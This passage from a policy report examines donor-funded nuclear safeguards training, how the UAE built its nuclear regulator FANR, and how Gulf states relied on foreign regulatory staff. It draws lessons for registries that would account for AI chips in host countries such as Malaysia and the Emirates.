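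NNSA used cruder measures in its reports to Congress. For years it reported how many foreigners its nonproliferation and international security programme had trained. It dropped that measure after a review in 2009 because the number did not capture the value of the training, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011). NNSA judged a wider safeguards initiative, whose technologies INSEP helped to test, by the number of safeguards systems other countries had installed and were using. GAO doubted that one number could cover so many aims. Managers replied that the White House budget office allowed them only a few published measures, and said they kept a broader set for internal use. The internal figures may well be better, but neither Congress nor the public received them.

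The same budget office had given the nonproliferation and international security programme its highest rating, "Effective", partly because the programme had made good progress toward its goals (White House's *National Nuclear Security Administration*). One of those goals was probably to train a certain number of people, so the rating is weak evidence that the training worked.

The European Commission's nuclear programme celebrated its 1,000th trainee in November 2015, but the Commission also acknowledged in a 2017 evaluation that the programme had made very limited use of outside evaluations of lasting effects. Officials argued that nuclear safety work aims to prevent accidents, and that a reduction is hard to measure when accidents are already rare. This is a fair defence for reactor safety but a poor one for accounting, because anyone with access to the IAEA's files can check whether a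 report arrived on time and agreed with the inspectors' count. A donor to a chip registry would have even less excuse for not measuring lasting effects, since it could compare the registry with a sample of serial numbers before the help began and again two years after it ended.

In March 2026 the EU's auditors were still criticising the Commission for having no up-to-date overall strategy for its nuclear safety aid and for not monitoring it rigorously, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors regrets lack of EU strategy and follow-up*.

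The most detailed audit covers a related EU programme that helps countries prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Like safeguards programmes, it provides training, equipment and help with laws. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence* (2018) found that the projects had delivered most of their outputs. The auditors believed that the programme had reduced the dangers somewhat, but they could not assess how much better prepared the countries had become because the Commission had set neither clear objectives nor useful indicators. Only a handful of training activities continued after the projects funding them ended. A third of the evaluations were incomplete for lack of documents, and the finished ones arrived on average 19 months after a project's final report.

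The number of countries with an Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access, rose from 122 in 2012 to 140 in 2022. GAO attributes the increase to outreach by the IAEA and its members. By the end of 2022, 77 of the 99 countries with a small quantities protocol had accepted the stricter version, and IAEA officials told GAO that INSEP had been a real help with this. One official also said that the countries that had not accepted it had no political objection, and mostly lacked capacity or had more urgent priorities. Outside help is most likely to work in such cases.

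Malaysia shows the limits of training officials when the obstacle is passing legislation. INSEP began helping it prepare to ratify the Additional Protocol in 2010. Japan's atomic energy agency held a workshop there on ratification in August 2014 and asked NNSA to assist, and COMPASS followed. Yet Malaysia did not update its atomic energy act until 2025, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor has still had to urge it to bring the protocol into force. The workshops may have taught officials exactly what the law should contain, but the officials could not pass it themselves.

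### Indonesia after ten years of help

Indonesia is probably the best example of what INSEP achieved. The partnership began in 2004 and covered regulations, training, national inspections and instruments that measure nuclear material without destroying a sample. By 2014 it was INSEP's most active partnership in Southeast Asia, and Indonesia had begun helping the United States explain the Additional Protocol to other countries in the region. That September, Indonesia's regulator, BAPETEN, joined NNSA and APSN in Jakarta to hold INSEP's first workshop on domestic inspections. BAPETEN also hosts APSN's website.

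Indonesia went from receiving safeguards training to co-organising it in about ten years. An authority that can teach its neighbours must have someone who understands the work well enough to explain it, so this is a good sign, but it doesn't prove self-sufficiency. Purvis does not say how many of the Indonesians trained in 2004 were still in their jobs, or who would have paid for the courses if NNSA had stopped. Indonesia also started from a fairly strong position, because its Additional Protocol had been in force since 1999.

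Thailand began working with the same donor seven years earlier but had made less progress. In 2014, seventeen years into the partnership, INSEP was still helping it to develop a regulatory framework for safeguards, strengthen its accounting system and prepare for its Additional Protocol. Part of the partnership concerned research reactors and radiation protection, so safeguards may not have had much attention in the early years. Still, the comparison suggests that the recipient's own government matters more than how long the help lasts.

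The clearest case of a recipient taking over funding from a donor comes from reactor safety. The EU and Ukraine built a training center for the staff of Ukraine's nuclear power plants, with €14 million from the EU and €26 million from Ukraine. The EU then stopped supporting plant operators there because it judged that they now earned enough to look after safety themselves. Unlike plant operators, regulators have nothing to sell, so they depend on government budgets or fees. Host states could charge data centers a registration fee for each chip, so the registry's income would grow with its workload.

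### Problems that keep coming back

Trained people leave, and a donor that trains individuals has to start again when they do. INSEP tries to avoid this by training local trainers and helping to develop courses on safeguards and nonproliferation, and it has also promoted an online learning system (APSN's *U.S. Efforts to Build Capacity to Implement IAEA Safeguards in Partner Countries*). These are sensible ideas, but the EU's auditors listed courses for trainers among the activities that rarely outlived their projects. A local trainer also needs a salary and new officials to teach. The problem would be worse for chips, because data centers can hire away good hardware inspectors soon after they are trained.

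Donors have their own priorities. INSEP's summaries of its work in six Southeast Asian countries all mention the Additional Protocol, which the United States has long campaigned for. In the Philippines, INSEP began with the protocol and planned to build on that cooperation later to work on ordinary accounting, inspections and record-keeping. That order is defensible, because the protocol requires a government to find out about more sites and activities. But a country with poor nuclear material records might have preferred to improve those first.

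The EU's auditors criticised the Commission for accepting project proposals on a first-come-first-served basis instead of concentrating money on the countries that posed the most direct risks to the EU. A host state that relies on foreign money for its chip registry should expect its donors to face the same pressure to give their own interests more weight. American auditors would presumably want the money to go where they fear smuggling to China, so Malaysia would be a high priority and Brazil a low one.

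The auditors found that training in the EU's programme was often too advanced for the recipient countries, because many of them lacked basic equipment. A ministry that still gets its import data in mismatched spreadsheets would have similar trouble with an elaborate tracking platform. It should probably start with a shared form and a simple database, and buy the platform once several operators have filed returns without errors.

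Courses also overlap. Several of the EU's projects repeated introductory training without reusing earlier material, partly because the web portal meant to hold it was incomplete. INSEP and the IAEA meet every quarter to avoid this, and the American, Japanese and South Korean training providers agreed to divide up their courses. Georgia found a better method. It wrote its own national action plan for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with 118 specific measures, and invited donors to the yearly meeting about it. One major donor outside the EU promised to align all its future help in the field with the plan.

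Projects in the EU's programme started, on average, more than 18 months after they were proposed. Countries that wanted a workshop to help them assess their needs or write a plan waited an average of 19 months for it. The Commission's research center cut the staff time available from 200 person-months in 2015 to 105 in 2017, even as the number of partner countries kept growing. According to the Commission's evaluation of its nuclear aid, poor project performance was partly due to recipients, whose few qualified people can absorb only a limited amount of help at once.

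In 2017 GAO found that four US nonproliferation programmes run by NNSA had no complete estimates of cost and schedule (GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*). Frank Klotz, then head of NNSA, replied that work with foreign governments was so uncertain that the estimates would be too broad to be useful (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2017). His objection is reasonable for the total cost, but a donor can still document who will take over the work and when. NNSA plans to hand some nuclear security work to Ukrainian partners, but GAO found that it had not documented the transition.

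### Who could do this for chips

The United States has the strongest motive to pay for chip accounting abroad, and it has useful data because exporters report their shipments to its government. It also has a method for dividing costs. In Russia, NNSA and the customs service put radiation detectors at 383 border crossings. The United States paid for 124 crossings, Russia paid for 123, and they shared the cost of the rest. When NNSA helps rich countries convert research reactors to safer fuel, it gives technical advice and the countries pay the large costs themselves. The same rule would suit the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

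If the United States helped other states account for AI chips, it would be both donor and exporter. It already has both roles in nuclear energy, where NNSA teaches American reactor developers about safeguards so that their designs will suit foreign buyers. NNSA also pays the fee for a 2026 course for American companies at European nuclear sites, held "in the interest of advancing American nuclear interests". Officials from one country told GAO that some states try to portray US funding of IAEA safeguards as a way to gain political influence over the agency. American and IAEA officials answer that the money pays for work the regular budget cannot cover. The funding could serve that purpose and still give the United States influence, since it provided nearly two-thirds of the voluntary cash for IAEA safeguards in 2022.

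In the nuclear case, the IAEA sets the reporting rules and sends the inspectors, which limits the damage from donors' conflicts of interest. For chips, the US government licenses the sale, checks the buyer and decides on the penalty. If a Malaysian official told an American adviser that customs had lost track of a shipment, the US government could use the admission in its next licensing decision, so the official would have good reason to say nothing. The adviser might also design a registry that is good at showing whether chips went to China but of little use for what Malaysian officials want to know, such as which companies owe tax on their servers.

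Japan looks like the most plausible adviser for Southeast Asia. Its nuclear training centre, ISCN, has taught domestic inspections, and Japanese officials already know the region's regulators. The centre's trainers would need colleagues who know servers. Japan sells few AI chips, although its companies supply materials and machines to the factories that make them, and it is a close American ally. South Korea has a similar academy but a larger commercial stake, because its companies make the memory in most advanced AI chips.

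The EU has the best experience of tracking material across borders, since its own inspectorate accounts for civil nuclear material in all its member states. Its main drawback is that it is slow. EU governments are negotiating the successor to the EU's nuclear aid programme, but the draft from the Council of the EU (2026) is based on the Euratom treaty, so help with chips would have to come from another budget.

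The United Arab Emirates could pay for shared training in the Gulf. The UAE and an international counterterrorism partnership were the main funders of a regional exercise on nuclear detection in 2016, and in 2023 the UAE set up its own programme to support IAEA safeguards. But it should not review its neighbours' chip records while it competes with them for data centers.

The least bad arrangement is probably for the United States to supply shipment data and some of the money, and for Japan or the EU to supply the advisers. The advisers would need a written promise that their notes will not go to the licensing officials at BIS. Congress may dislike paying for advice whose results it cannot see, but it could ask for a few agreed figures each year, such as the share of operators that reported on time and the number of trained staff still in their jobs. Congress would learn more from these figures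 than it did from NNSA's count of trainees.

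## How the United Arab Emirates built a nuclear regulator for the Barakah plant

The United Arab Emirates paid for most of the help that poorer countries get from donors. In 2008 it had no nuclear industry and no agency that had ever licensed a reactor. Today four large reactors at Barakah, on the coast of Abu Dhabi, generate about a quarter of the country's electricity. Its regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), now advises other countries. In 2025 FANR helped Bangladesh review its import and export controls as part of COMPASS, according to Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026).

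The Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) is probably the best local example of a technical authority built from nothing for a Gulf government that wants a compute registry. FANR keeps a register of the radioactive sources that hospitals and companies use, which is much closer to keeping track of chips than the reactor work that most accounts of FANR cover.

### From a policy paper to four reactors

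The fullest record of the early years is the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011), a report by 13 foreign regulators and a few IAEA staff who spent ten days with the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) in December 2011. Officials began work on a nuclear policy in 2006, consulted for 11 months at home and with supplier countries and the IAEA, and published the policy in April 2008. The government promised to follow IAEA standards and not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, two processes that can also produce material for bombs.

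The nuclear law followed on 23 September 2009. The government had sent a draft to the IAEA, France, South Korea, Russia and the United States for comment. French, Korean and American companies were then competing to supply the reactors, so the UAE was also learning what kind of regulator the bidders' governments would accept.

The law created FANR, merged five older radiation regulators into it, and made it the only body that could license nuclear activities. Doing nuclear work without a licence is a crime. FANR's inspectors may enter a site at any time, and operators must hand over whatever information FANR needs, even if it is proprietary or concerns a supplier.

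An agreement with the United States on nuclear trade took effect in December 2009. It legally bound the Emirates to their promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it required them to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States licensed any exports under the agreement. The Emirates ratified the protocol in 2010. They chose Korean reactors, but the design contained American technology, so the purchase also required American consent.

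On 23 December 2009 the president, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, founded the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) to own the Barakah plant. Four days later, when the nuclear regulator, FANR, had formally existed for three months, ENEC announced that a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) would build the plant.

FANR issued its first licence, for selecting a site, on 28 February 2010, 26 days after ENEC applied. The short review is less concerning because the licence did not cover whether the site was suitable. In July 2010 FANR allowed ENEC to prepare the site and to have the reactor vessel and other large parts made. ENEC applied to build the first two reactors that December. FANR approved their construction in July 2012 and that of the other two in September 2014.

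The last step, licensing the plant to operate, took much longer. ENEC applied to operate Units 1 and 2 on 26 March 2015, and FANR licensed Unit 1 almost five years later, on 16 February 2020, according to the United Arab Emirates' *Fourth National Report Under the Joint Convention*, an official report on nuclear waste. The IAEA's *United Arab Emirates* (2020) reports that the operator finished loading the fuel in March 2020. The four units began commercial operation in April 2021, March 2022, February 2023 and September 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026).

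The 2011 plan was to start the first reactor in 2017 and finish all four by 2020, but both milestones came about four years late. The programme was still a considerable achievement, since the country was the first newcomer in 27 years to build a nuclear power plant, according to the IAEA's *United Arab Emirates* (2022).

### Borrowed people and borrowed reviews

FANR could not wait for Emirati graduates to become senior regulators, so it recruited senior regulators from abroad. Its director general, William Travers, had run the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Most of the other senior staff also came from countries with long-established regulators, and by 2011 FANR employed specialists of 22 nationalities. It also took over experienced radiation protection staff from one of its predecessors. They knew the hospitals and companies that FANR would have to license.

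FANR's staff of about 30 technical reviewers was too small to check the design of a nuclear plant, so FANR signed contracts with three groups of engineering firms and research institutes, mostly from North America and Europe. These contractors contributed about 18 person-years, half of the work on the first construction licence.

FANR divided this work into seven technical packages and an eighth to combine the results. Each technical package had a leader from FANR and a counterpart from the contractor. The contractors drafted questions for ENEC and a written evaluation of each part of the design. The FANR leader could approve, change or reject the questions, FANR staff checked the evaluations, and FANR's board made the final decision. To judge contractors' work, an agency needs a few employees who could have done it themselves. The IAEA reviewers thought FANR had them. They were less satisfied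 with inspections, where FANR had no clear procedure for supervising its consultants.

FANR saved the most effort by relying on South Korea's review. Barakah is a modified copy of Units 3 and 4 at South Korea's Shin Kori plant, which the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS) had already assessed. FANR sorted each section of ENEC's safety analysis into one of two categories.

The Emirati regulator did its own review wherever the technology was new, the design differed from the Korean plant, the equipment contributed heavily to overall risk, or new safety findings had appeared since the Korean approval. It also did its own review where conditions in the Emirates differed from those in Korea, such as sandstorms, warmer cooling water and a grid that runs at a different frequency.

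FANR could adopt the Korean conclusion for the remaining sections, about 60 percent of the total, if the Korean rules met FANR's own requirements, KINS had clearly explained the technical basis, and nothing important had changed.

This arrangement had two weaknesses. The IAEA's reviewers warned FANR about conflicts of interest after noticing that, in one case, KINS seemed to be providing a service to ENEC, the company FANR was using KINS's work to judge. Then in 2013 Korean investigators discovered that a supplier had forged test certificates for safety cables at Shin Kori 3 and 4, the plant FANR was using as its reference. The forgery concerned parts, so it did not invalidate the Korean assessment of the design, but it showed that a regulator that adopts a foreign review can't tell whether the documents the review relies on are genuine.

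Officials running a chip registry could sort their evidence in much the same way. They could accept a vendor's or a foreign government's record of which chips left the factory and who bought them, because these facts do not change after the sale. They would have to check for themselves where the chips are now and whether they work, since a convincing document may be false, as with the Korean cables.

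### Staff, money and training

The 2011 staff figures come from the IAEA's review. Later figures come from FANR's annual reports and press briefings, as reported by Emirates 24/7 for 2018, TRENDS MENA (*Emiratis make up 74% of Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation workforce*) for 2022, Rasheed (*76% of UAE’s nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis*) for 2024, and Aletihad for February 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages.

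| Year | Staff | Share of Emiratis | Emiratis | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 128 | 53% | 68 | 60 |
| 2018 | 241 | 66% | 159 | 82 |
| 2022 | 248 | 74% | 184 | 64 |
| 2024 | 254 | 76% | 193 | 61 |
| 2026 | 245 | 79% | 194 | 51 |

FANR raised the Emirati share of its staff mainly by hiring more Emiratis, whose number almost tripled. It has reduced its foreign staff only in recent years, and still has nearly as many foreigners as in 2011. This suggests that a government building a similar regulator may need foreign experts for much longer than a three-year contract. The IAEA's reviewers wanted FANR to set targets for Emiratis at every level, but did not think it should aim for an all-Emirati staff, because experts from abroad were valuable.

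The Emirati share of FANR's total staff can mislead, because in 2011 most of its Emirati employees held entry-level jobs and had a science degree but no relevant experience. By early 2026, Emiratis made up 78 percent of its nuclear inspectors, and 73 percent of its Emirati employees worked in technical roles. These figures are better evidence that FANR has trained Emiratis for technical work, but they do not show who does the hardest analysis.

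FANR starts training people before it hires them. In 2009 it set up a scholarship scheme with ENEC and Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, which sent students to universities in the United States, France and Britain. By late 2011 the scheme supported 166 students at home and abroad. Each had to work in the nuclear sector for five years afterwards and could choose between FANR and ENEC on comparable terms. The IAEA listed this choice as a good practice. The comparable terms also kept ENEC from outbidding FANR for graduates. They were easy to arrange because the state owned ENEC, whereas a private company such as Microsoft would have no reason to agree to them.

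New Emirati engineers each got a mentor and a work plan. FANR also ran a small one-year course for engineers and physicists. The third group had seven graduates, according to Gulf News' *Third batch of engineers, physicists complete one-year intensive development programme*. To become an inspector, an employee took two weeks of training in inspection and three days at the justice ministry on the duties of a judicial officer. A committee then reviewed the candidate's experience and interviewed them before issuing an inspector's card. FANR has qualified more than 90 inspectors so far. The classroom part would be easy to copy for chip inspectors, since almost any ministry could fund less than three weeks of courses, but the experience that the committee looks for takes longer to gain.

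FANR plans its budget three years ahead, and the finance department examines it in some detail. In 2011 FANR's board approved a proposal to raise most of its funding from licence fees. The IAEA's review gives no amounts. Fees can protect a regulator from a finance ministry that wants to cut its staff, but this protection is weaker at Barakah because the state owns the largest fee payer. A registry that charged many private data centers would be better protected.

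### Accounting for fuel and for radioactive sources

Each Barakah reactor holds 241 fuel assemblies, which are long bundles of uranium-filled rods. Every assembly has a serial number, so the accountants can count them. The fuel comes from abroad, goes into storage at the plant, spends several years in a reactor and then cools in a pool of water. Nawah, the company that ENEC and KEPCO set up to run the plant, keeps the records, FANR checks them, and the IAEA verifies the result.

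The four reactors together hold 964 fuel assemblies, and each assembly moves only a few times in its life. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could hold about a hundred times as many chips, and technicians would replace some of them every week.

FANR is responsible for safeguards as well as safety, and in 2011 it signed an agreement with the Korean body that controls nuclear material to learn from its experience. In 2025 it carried out 48 inspections related to safeguards and 98 on import and export controls, according to Aletihad. It made 36 inspections at Barakah, which also covered safety and security. These took almost 1,300 person-days, or about 36 person-days each. No chip registry would have enough staff to inspect every data center this thoroughly.

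There is outside evidence that the accounting works. In 2025, for the third year running, the IAEA drew its "broader conclusion" about the Emirates, meaning that it found that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use and saw no sign of undeclared material or activities. The current run of these conclusions began 13 years after the country ratified the Additional Protocol.

The register of radioactive sources is the part of FANR's work most like a chip registry. When FANR took over in 2009, hospitals, oil service companies and others were already using sources under older rules, and several authorities divided the supervision. FANR had to find these users and bring them under one licence.

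By December 2011 the regulator had received 580 applications, issued 413 licences and made at least 150 inspections. Its radiation safety department had 29 people. The department used a database that the IAEA offers to regulators instead of commissioning a new one, and discussed with the agency how to adapt it.

Licence applicants must list the radioactive material they hold. To import a radioactive source, a user needs a permit from FANR, which checks that the user has a licence and that the new source fits within the inventory the licence allows. Users also need written approval to transfer or dispose of the more dangerous sources. FANR signed agreements with the federal customs authority and Dubai's customs service to enforce these rules at the border. The same rules, applied to chips, would be a fairly complete design for a compute registry.

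FANR's oversight of radiation sources also had gaps. Some groups of users did not respond properly to the call for applications, and FANR considered a shorter form for dentists. It was holding about ten radioactive sources of uncertain origin in safekeeping while it looked for their owners, and it had told the IAEA that another was missing. The reviewers also criticised FANR for approving a cancer treatment machine before anyone had inspected the building.

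Still, a mid-sized department licensed more than 400 existing users in about two years. That is a more useful precedent for Malaysia's 117 data center projects than the long review of one nuclear plant. The work has kept growing. In 2025 FANR issued around 1,770 licences to medical and other facilities and more than 1,600 import and export permits. It also put its import and export procedures on a single digital platform that year, according to Aletihad's *FANR highlights nuclear safety, security achievements in 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

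### What the IAEA's reviewers found

The Emirates has invited repeated IAEA missions and has published at least the most detailed report. The 2011 team made 18 recommendations and 39 suggestions, though the IAEA warns against treating such numbers as a grade. The team was "impressed by the speed" with which the country had set up its regulator, FANR (IAEA 2011), but it also saw many vacancies there and worried that FANR might come to depend on a few key people. Its more serious criticisms were about matters less urgent than the reactors. The country had not finished its policy on radioactive waste, nobody was clearly responsible for abandoned radioactive sources, and the roles of the emergency services needed to be clarified.

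FANR acted on much of this. It revised its main radiation safety regulation to clarify points the reviewers had raised, and issued rules on storing and disposing of waste. A team returned for ten days in 2015 to check progress, according to the UAE Mission to the IAEA's *UAE hosts IAEA's IRRS follow-up mission to review the progress* (2015). A separate mission that year reviewed emergency preparedness and made its own recommendations, and a later visit found that the country had dealt with most of them, according to World Nuclear News' *UAE enhances nuclear emergency preparedness*.

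Some of the less urgent work fell behind. The 2009 law set up a trust fund to pay for dismantling the reactors, but FANR was still drafting the regulation for it in 2020, the year Unit 1 received its fuel. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported in November 2026 that FANR was still developing its requirements for staff qualifications, five years after the plant began commercial operation.

These reviews deserve more trust than the IAEA's descriptions of COMPASS because they contain specific and sometimes embarrassing findings. But they are not entirely independent, because the government asks for them and the 2011 team included one reviewer from KINS and one from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, both of which had cooperation agreements with FANR. The reviews also focused mainly on safety, so they contain much less about how well FANR accounts for nuclear material.

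### Would FANR have said no?

The 2009 law gave FANR the right to refuse a licence. *Independent regulator to monitor UAE nuclear power*, a newspaper article republished by Harvard's Belfer Center, described a regulator with "the clout to halt work". The IAEA's 2011 team judged FANR's independence "high and satisfactory", but based this on the law and on interviews. When the team asked what would happen if FANR could not approve the plant in time, its managers gave assurances that safety would come first. The team acknowledged that the question was still hypothetical.

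The delay to Unit 1 is some evidence of FANR's independence. ENEC had planned to start commercial operation in May 2017. The builders completed the reactor in March 2018, according to the IAEA's *United Arab Emirates* (2019), but it stood idle for almost two years before FANR issued the licence. An idle reactor is very expensive, and the state owned this one, so a rubber-stamp regulator would probably have approved it sooner.

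However, ENEC and Nawah announced the postponements themselves and said the people who would run the reactor needed more time to prepare. An IAEA team that visited in mid-2018 also found the country well focused but with "some work" left to do, and advised the operator, among other things, to complete its preparations (IAEA). The delay therefore shows that FANR was willing to make a state company wait when the company agreed it was not ready. It is weaker evidence that FANR would overrule a company that insisted it was ready, and there is no public case of FANR refusing ENEC a reactor licence.

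Critics who doubt FANR's independence can point to the president's role in creating it and appointing its head. Sheikh Khalifa, then the president, approved the law that created the regulator and, three months later, founded the company it regulates. The 2011 review describes FANR's board as appointing the director general, but Zawya's *UAE President issues a federal decree appointing Director General* reports that the current president appointed Hamad Al Kaabi himself in June 2026. Al Kaabi had represented the Emirates at the IAEA for many years and promoted its nuclear programme there. He knows the subject thoroughly, but his former job was to reassure other countries about Barakah, and a regulator sometimes has to disclose problems that alarm them.

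The procedure is also rather closed. FANR held no public hearings on its first licences. A company that disagreed with a decision could appeal only to the board that had made it. The IAEA's reviewers suggested having an independent body hear appeals.

Other critics objected to the plant itself. Paul Dorfman, a British energy researcher, argued before it opened that the reactors lacked some safety features of new European designs and that the Gulf was too dangerous for them. The danger proved real in May 2026, when a drone set fire to a generator outside the plant's inner perimeter, and Unit 3 lost outside power and had to rely on emergency diesel generators. Radiation levels stayed normal. World Nuclear News reported that an IAEA team that visited in October praised FANR's oversight of the event and the quick return of outside power, but recommended stronger emergency arrangements and closer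 coordination between safety and security. The strike is hardly evidence against FANR, since the government had decided to build reactors in the Gulf before FANR existed.

### How far the example carries over to chips

FANR had ten years and five months between the nuclear law and the first operating licence, which is far too long for chips. The construction licence is a fairer comparison, because FANR issued it less than three years after its founding, but even that would be slow for a chip registry.

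FANR also wrote its rules and trained its inspectors years before Barakah had any nuclear fuel. A chip registry in the Emirates or Malaysia would open with large numbers of chips already in use and more arriving every month, so its first task would be to make operators declare what they have, as FANR did with the users of radioactive sources. The registry should set a deadline and accept that the first declarations will contain mistakes.

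Dealing with one operator at one site helped FANR greatly. Its managers met ENEC every week during the construction review, and its inspectors could live next to the plant. A registry could work this closely with perhaps the two or three largest data centers in a country. This might cover most of the chips in the Emirates, where G42 and its partners dominate. In Malaysia it would leave out most operators, probably including those most likely to be involved in smuggling, because smugglers would rather use small companies that inspectors don't visit.

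The United Arab Emirates also had a strong reason to regulate well, because it might not have been able to buy the reactors without an Additional Protocol and a credible regulator. The United States has begun to attach conditions to chip sales too, but the nuclear conditions were in a treaty-like agreement that both sides expected to last for decades. It therefore made sense to send teenagers abroad to study for jobs they would start five years later. Few governments will train people that far ahead for export rules that the next US administration may rewrite.

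FANR's greatest advantage was that the operator could not fuel a reactor without its permission, and nobody can hide a nuclear power plant. A data center runs just as well with unregistered chips, so a chip registry needs another way to enforce registration. Import permits are the obvious one, since FANR already uses them for radioactive sources, but they would not help with chips that are already in the country or that smugglers bring in. For those, the electricity supply may be more useful. A new data hall needs a large grid connection, often from a state-owned utility, and the utility could refuse to turn on the power until the operator had registered its chips.

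## Foreign staff and contractors in Gulf regulators

FANR still employed about fifty foreigners in 2026, nearly 17 years after its founding. Saudi Arabia instead bought much of its nuclear regulator's early work from the Finnish government, while Dubai and Bahrain hired foreigners to run whole agencies. A registry of AI chips would need similar help, but most of the experts it could recruit work for the companies it would inspect.

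### Finnish help for the Saudi nuclear regulator

Finland's Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) began helping Saudi Arabia set up a nuclear regulator in April 2014. STUK was to help develop the regulator's safety regulations, train its staff and assist with recruitment (Dalton, 2014, *Finland To Help Saudi Arabia Set Up Nuclear Regulator*). Its client was King Abdullah City for Atomic and Renewable Energy (K.A.CARE), the state body that promoted nuclear power. The future regulator remained a division of K.A.CARE until 2018, so for four years STUK was planning the regulator on behalf of the organisation from which it would need to be independent.

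Because STUK was a public authority, the Saudis had to sign a temporary agreement with Finpro, Finland's export promotion body, according to the Finnish Government's bill *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi säteilyturvakeskuksesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2015). The bill proposed moving STUK's foreign consulting to a state-owned company. The consulting had a turnover of about €5 million in 2014, roughly 12 percent of STUK's activity, and clients paid its full cost. At most ten people would move to the company, which would buy other expertise from STUK at market prices.

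Few experts were available even at full price. Demand exceeded what STUK could supply, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *The Finnish Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority's (STUK) international expert services* (2015). The bill also required STUK not to neglect its supervision at home to staff projects abroad. The rule was sensible for Finland, but it means a client can lose its advisers whenever the lending agency gets busy.

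The Finnish government approved STUK International's founding documents only in November 2016, two and a half years into the Saudi project. In *State-owned STUK International will start operations* (2016), the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health promised that the company would be clearly separate from the regulator, STUK, but proposed two people from STUK for its five-member board.

The two countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in September 2015, 17 months after the work began. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle yhteistyöstä ydinenergian rauhanomaisessa käytössä* (2016) acknowledges that the cooperation had no legal framework until then. The agreement covers exchanges of experts and lets either side state in advance how the other may use or pass on its information. Foreign advisers to a chip registry should be covered by such a clause from their first day,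 because they will see operators' confidential records almost immediately.

The most visible result is a set of 16 regulations, listed in Saudi Arabia's report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety (Kingdom of Saudi Arabia, 2023). One of them covers accounting for nuclear material. For each regulation, the drafters first set out the planned content and references. A Saudi committee, international experts, other Saudi organisations and an IAEA mission then reviewed the draft, and the Saudis discussed the comments with STUK after each round. The regulator also put the texts on a public consultation website before its board approved them. STUK also helped to write inspection procedures for research reactors.

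In March 2018 the division became the Nuclear and Radiological Regulatory Commission (NRRC), which reports to the prime minister. Training its staff has taken longer than writing its rules. Fifteen employees spent 18 months in South Korea on a nuclear safety course run with KINS, the Korean regulator whose review FANR had relied on. K.A.CARE separately gave about forty engineers more than two years of Korean training in designing a small reactor called SMART, then suspended its plans to build small reactors. Chip inspectors' training could be wasted in the same way if it covered only one generation of servers. Courses in stocktaking and in tracing a company's owners would stay useful for much longer.

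The NRRC continues to buy expertise. It received the site application for the first nuclear power plant in May 2022 and hired an experienced foreign organisation to help review it. It says that such contracts should also pass knowledge to its staff. Rawaj HCM's *Probabilistic Safety Assessment Expert*, a recruiter's advertisement for an unnamed Saudi government body, requires at least ten years' experience in nuclear science or engineering. The expert would review documents for a reactor's construction licence and train staff on the job. The employer is almost certainly the NRRC, since no other Saudi agency licenses reactors. Hiring one person for both tasks saves money, but a licensing deadline could easily leave the expert little time to train staff.

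An IAEA team found in 2018 that Saudi Arabia was "extensively using" technical support from experienced nuclear countries, and IAEA reviewers praised how it had modelled the staff and skills its regulator would need. In 2023 another team judged the regulatory programme well established for its age and suggested that the NRRC consider a competence framework for building and maintaining skills (IAEA, 2023). So nine years after STUK arrived, the Saudis had a full set of rules but still needed a better system for keeping skilled people. The 2023 review dealt mainly with radiation safety, so it does not show how well the NRRC accounts for nuclear material.

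### Foreign chief executives in Dubai and Bahrain

The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a zone with its own English-language commercial law. Companies there follow rules modelled on those of London and other large markets, so a regulator hired from abroad can start work without learning a new legal system. Mondo Visione's *Dubai Financial Services Authority Annual Report 2024 Published* (2025) puts the number of regulated entities at 902, up 14 percent in a year. In 2024 the DFSA took enforcement action against five firms and three individuals and imposed fines totalling $2.5 million.

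Foreigners held the post of chief executive throughout the DFSA's first twenty years. David Knott and Ian Johnston came from Australia's securities regulator, and Bryan Stirewalt had been a bank supervisor in the United States. The DFSA trains Emirati graduates through its Tomorrow's Regulatory Leaders scheme, but none of them became chief executive in that period. If a registry starts with a foreign director, a foreigner will therefore probably still hold the post after the first contract ends.

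A foreign regulator who disagrees with the government can lose their job. In 2004, before Dubai's financial centre opened, the government dismissed the DFSA's two most senior regulators, Ian Hay Davison and Phillip Thorpe, after a dispute over the regulator's independence. Qatar soon hired Thorpe to run its own new financial regulator. Thorpe could risk the dispute because other governments wanted his skills, but a mid-level inspector with children in a local school has much more to lose.

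Bahrain's Telecommunications Regulatory Authority had foreign general directors in its early years and later a Bahraini one, Mohamed Bubashait. By 2022 the post had returned to a foreigner, Philip Marnick, who had been in charge of radio spectrum at the British regulator Ofcom. This return to foreign leadership isn't necessarily a failure. Telecoms technology changes quickly, and AI chips change even faster, so a government may reasonably look abroad again when it needs someone who has already dealt with the latest problem.

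### Nationalisation rules

All the Gulf states want their citizens to take over jobs from foreigners, a policy the Emirates calls Emiratisation. Since 2022 the federal government has required private companies with at least 50 employees to raise the Emirati share of their skilled staff by two percentage points a year, to reach 10 percent by the end of 2026. Companies that miss the target pay a monthly fine for each Emirati they are short.

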